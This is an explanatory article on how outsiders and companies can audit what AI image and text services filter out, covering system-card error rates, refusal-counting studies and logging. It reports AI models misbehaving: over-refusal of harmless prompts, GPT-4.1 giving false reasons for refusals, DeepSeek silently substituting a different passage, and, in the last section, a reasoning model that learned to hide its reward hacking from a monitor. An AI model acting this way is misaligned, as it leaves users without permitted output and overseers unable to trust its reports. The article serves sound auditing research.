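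The results for ethnicity were mixed. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias, but its scores in their main table never exceeded the original model's. All of these scores measure how similar pictures are, so they don't show how many women or Black people disappeared. A more direct test would give the prompt "a person" to the original model, the original model with an output filter, and the edited model, then count who appears in the pictures.

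## Who can see what was removed?

For a closed service, only the company could run that test, because it requires the original model, the filter and the edited model. How much anyone else can learn depends on how the company removes unwanted outputs and whether the removal leaves a mark. The table compares five arrangements, assuming that the company keeps full records:

| Arrangement | What the user sees | What an outside auditor sees | What the company sees |
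| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanked output | A blank in place of the picture | How often each prompt ends in a blank | The rejected picture, its score and the filter's version |
| Silent retry | An ordinary picture | Delivered pictures, and perhaps longer waits for some prompts | Every attempt, including the rejected ones |
| Silent substitution | An ordinary picture or answer | Delivered outputs, and perhaps signs of a different model | The flagged output and its replacement |
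| Filtered training data | Whatever the model draws | The model's pictures, plus the dataset if it is public | The deleted items, but not what the model would have drawn if it had learned from them |
| Altered weights | Whatever the edited model draws | The edited model's pictures, plus the original's if both sets of weights are public | Pictures from both versions, but no individual rejections |

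Silent retries hide even the number of rejected pictures. Because of the extra attempts, a prompt whose pictures pass half the time should take about twice as long as one whose pictures always pass. An auditor could look for such delays, but busy servers also cause them, and a service could avoid them by running several attempts at once.

*FARE* (2026) deals with companies that submit an image service for certification and later change the model or the software around it. The auditor learns what the certified service's pictures look like, then judges individual new pictures against them. This test might catch a company that had swapped in a different model, but it is poorly suited to catching a stricter filter, because every picture that passes the filter is one the certified service could also have produced. To notice that bikinis had become rarer, the auditor would have to compare how often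 they appear in two large sets of pictures.

### What a company can document

An output filter decides separately on each picture. The company can log those decisions, number each version of the filter, compare versions on the same pictures, and switch the filter off for a test. If a user complains that the service never shows mastectomy scars, an engineer can look up how many such pictures the filter rejected and adjust the threshold.

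Outsiders cannot easily see what was removed if the company keeps the filter and its logs secret. The developers of Stable Diffusion's safety checker did not name the 17 concepts it screens for, and researchers could recover them only because the code and embeddings were public. A company can also change a filter without telling anyone.

Avoiding content at training time leaves no rejected picture to look up. A model that has unlearned mastectomy scars draws an unscarred chest, and nothing records that a scar might have been there. But the company can document what it changed. For data filtering, it can publish the classifier, the threshold and the number of items deleted from each category. For altered weights, it can publish the editing method and compare pictures made before and after the edit. Once it releases the weights, anyone can test that exact version years later, which is impossible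 with a filter that exists only on the company's servers.

Companies may disclose little about what they removed. OpenAI's 2022 account of DALL·E 2 reported how much training data the filters had deleted and which words had become rarer. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions "rigorous filtering" of the training data but gives no such numbers, and the card for version 2.0 does not describe the training data at all.

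### The error rates in OpenAI's system cards

Both cards do report how often unsafe pictures get past the checks. For version 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts that it had written to elicit forbidden pictures, and compared them with version 2.0:

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
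| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, either overall or in any policy category. Some amount to only a few pictures. For sexual content, the rate was 2.07% for version 2.0, 0.52% for Sunburst and 1.04% for Flare. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures from version 2.0, one from Sunburst and two from Flare.

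OpenAI's earlier *System Card* (2026), for version 2.0, reports that the checks missed 27 unsafe pictures out of 3,112, or 0.9%, rather than 1.64%. Neither card explains the difference, which could come from the prompts, the grading or the version of the safeguards. Someone who compared 0.9% in the April card with 1.09% in the September card might conclude that the product had become less safe, but the September test, which ran both versions, found no significant change.

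Neither card reports how often the checks reject harmless pictures, or breaks down rejections by the gender, skin tone or age of the people shown. In OpenAI's April test, the grader judged 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures acceptable. OpenAI could have calculated how often the checks reject harmless pictures by counting how many of those 2,427 they would have blocked. Instead, OpenAI's card gives a "safe output" score of 99.1%, which counts an acceptable picture as safe whether or not the checks would have blocked it, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

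The September card has a similar problem. It defines "unsafe generation blocked" as any adversarial prompt that the safeguards blocked, with no image shown. Under that definition, wrongly blocking a harmless picture would count as a success.

Neither card gives a figure for wrongful rejections. The closest is a remark about the monitor for biological risks. OpenAI tested it on 772 images for version 2.0 and found its precision, the share of flagged items that really broke the policy, comparable to that of its text filters, but the card doesn't give either precision figure.

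### Counting refusals from outside

Image generators that handle harmful prompts more safely also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In the OVERT tests, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.898 between the two. They measured this without access to the systems' internals, so outsiders could do the same for ChatGPT Images.

OVERT contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, such as privacy, violence and self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of them by converting questions from an older test set for language models, then removed prompts it classified as harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed that more than 92% of those the model had passed were harmless. The researchers tested four systems on a sample of 1,800 prompts and a fifth, by hand, on a smaller sample.

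They counted a refusal whenever a system returned no picture or a completely masked one. The sign of a refusal differed by system: an error message from Imagen 3 and the DALL·E 3 API, certain words in the reply from DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, a black image from FLUX1.1-Pro, and a flag from the checker added to Stable Diffusion 3.5. For the last two, the refusals were rejected outputs. Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 check both prompts and pictures, so an error message could mean that the service refused the request or that it generated a picture and then rejected it.

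Average refusal rates ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. Through the programming interface, the rate for DALL·E 3 was only 18.5%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied stricter policies with the same filters because it serves the general public. If so, ChatGPT users and developers would have got very different impressions of what DALL·E 3 could draw.

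A count of refusals can't detect silent substitution. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini rewrite harmless prompts about illegal activities to make refusals less likely. DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning. A service that rewrote prompts this way without telling anyone would look much less restrictive in an audit that counted refusals, even though more than half of the users whose prompts were rewritten would get pictures of something they had not asked for.

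Error messages can be even less informative. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) sent 5,940 requests to each of four image-editing systems. Alibaba's Qwen service answered some requests with "Error code: 404", which normally means a web page doesn't exist. The errors persisted after three retries, and the study counted them as blocks along with explicit refusals, because nobody outside Alibaba could tell what had caused them.

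Alibaba also publishes the model behind its service, so the study ran the same requests on a local copy. If the local copy edits a picture and the service does not, the software around the model is probably responsible. The study could not make this comparison for the Google and OpenAI systems it tested, because their weights are not public.

### Changes that nobody announced

An audit also describes a service only on the day of the test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, which repeats the same test about every two weeks. The system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues, and counts error codes and phrases such as "I can't repeat" as refusals. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

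Dai and colleagues also submitted the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use without generating any text. This let them study a filter separately from a model. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence, including one that mentioned the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. GPT-4.1, by contrast, most often refused pages about American political figures. A ChatGPT user could not have separated these effects, because an answer has to get past both the model and any filter.

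The repeated tests revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing 2 of 10 pages about abortion, having previously refused none. Each topic had only about ten pages, so these increases amount to only a few refusals each.

To check whether chance could explain the changes on abortion, Dai and colleagues sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed in less obvious ways to repeat it the other 12 times. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. It refused a page about anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. A single query of that page would therefore show no refusal one time in four.

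Dai and colleagues could not tell whether a new policy caused the changes in the models. The moderation endpoint gave the same results between its public updates, so in this case the separate filter was more stable than the models, even though a company can change a filter more easily than a model.

The reasons given for refusals were not reliable evidence. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70% of its refusals. It refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs, saying the page was too long, but it had repeated longer pages in more than 380 other cases in the data.

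AI Watchman's refusal rates also don't count silent substitution. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced a different one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". They also found answers that left out parts of a page or stopped partway through, but identifying these took so much manual work that they did not add them to regular monitoring.

Money is another obstacle. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly tests of DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Repeating each query often enough to measure the uncertainty could multiply that by 100, to more than a million dollars.

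### Working backward from delivered pictures

An auditor who has only the delivered pictures can sometimes estimate the model distribution by reweighting, which counts each picture 1/a(x) times. The same rule works for kinds of picture if the auditor knows what share of each kind passes. Suppose a service makes 1,000 attempts at "a mother feeding her baby", leaves a blank for each rejected picture, and delivers these:

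| Kind of picture | Delivered | Acceptance probability | Delivered ÷ acceptance probability | Estimated share of what the model drew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeding from a bottle | 475 | 0.95 | 500 | 50% |
| Breastfeeding under a blanket | 240 | 0.80 | 300 | 30% |
| Breastfeeding, breast visible | 20 | 0.10 | 200 | 20% |

Pictures with a visible breast make up 2.7% of the 735 delivered, but an estimated 20% of those the model generated. That estimate depends on 20 delivered pictures, each counted ten times. If 16 had happened to get through instead, the estimate would be 17%, and with 24 it would be 23%.

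Errors in the acceptance probability matter even more. If only 5% of these pictures pass, rather than 10%, the 20 delivered ones represent 400, and the estimate rises to 33%. An auditor can't reliably measure the pass rate by running the classifier on photographs, because the Stable Diffusion checker flagged photographs about six times as often as generated pictures in the studies of its errors by group. Only someone who has counted the generated pictures that did not pass can give a reliable figure.

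Weighting by kind also doesn't restore the variety lost within each kind. The 20 pictures that passed might all show the mother from a distance. Counting each one ten times would give the right number of pictures with a visible breast, but would make it look as if the model never drew a close-up.

If the filter rejects every picture with a visible breast, none remain to be weighted. The service would then deliver 475 bottle pictures and 240 blanket pictures, or 66% and 34%. A model that never drew a visible breast, and drew the other two kinds in the same 5-to-3 ratio, would lead to the same mix.

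Blanks can distinguish these two models. If N is the number of attempts, including those that ended in a blank, then

share of outputs that can never pass ≈ 1 − (1/N) × Σ 1/a(x)

where the sum covers the delivered pictures. Here the weighted counts are 500 and 300, which account for 800 of the 1,000 attempts. The other 200 must have produced something that the filter always rejects. The auditor would know how much was missing, though not what it showed. Under silent retries, N is unknown and even this calculation is impossible.

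### Logs and unfiltered samples

To see what was removed, an auditor needs a record of every attempt. The record should include the prompt, the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's score or stated reason, the decision, and what the service did next. It also has to link attempts made for the same request, because otherwise a picture that passed on the third try looks the same as one that passed on the first.

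These records would be enough to calculate the acceptance probability for each prompt, but not for pictures of women, older people or breastfeeding mothers, because somebody has to look at the pictures to identify who is in them. The company could keep a random sample of accepted and rejected pictures for people to label without knowing the filter's decisions. Some rejected pictures may be illegal or too private to hand over, so the auditor might have to inspect the sample at the company or check only part of it.

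Logs cover only what users ask for. If users learn that a service blocks medical pictures, they may stop requesting them, and the rejections will disappear from the log even though the filter has not changed. An auditor therefore also needs to send chosen prompts to the model with the filter off. If a model draws something 1% of the time, 300 unfiltered samples have a 95% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.99^300). If the filter always rejects it, an auditor will not find an example among the delivered pictures, however many they check.

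When a developer alters a model's weights, samples made with the same prompts before and after the change can show what was removed. Data filtering is harder to audit. A list of deleted items shows what the model did not learn from, but finding out how the deletions changed its pictures requires training a second model on the full dataset. OpenAI did this with GLIDE, but few auditors could afford to do it with a current model.

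### When the warning signs disappear

Even complete logs can mislead if the company trains its model to avoid the signs that a monitor looks for. Google encountered a version of this problem with a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers can read that reasoning for evidence of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that directly shaped the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training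 process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the decline.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for hacking-related words would have seen a 61% improvement while the behavior got worse.

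This was a small run that produced no released model, and the analogy with output filters is limited. A filter that only withholds pictures doesn't change the model, so it can't train the model to hide anything. The analogy is closer if a company trains the model on the filter's decisions. An image model trained to avoid rejections might draw fewer forbidden pictures, or it might draw more that the classifier misses. The log would show fewer rejections in both cases. To find out which had happened, the company would need people, or a classifier not used in the training, to examine the pictures that passed.
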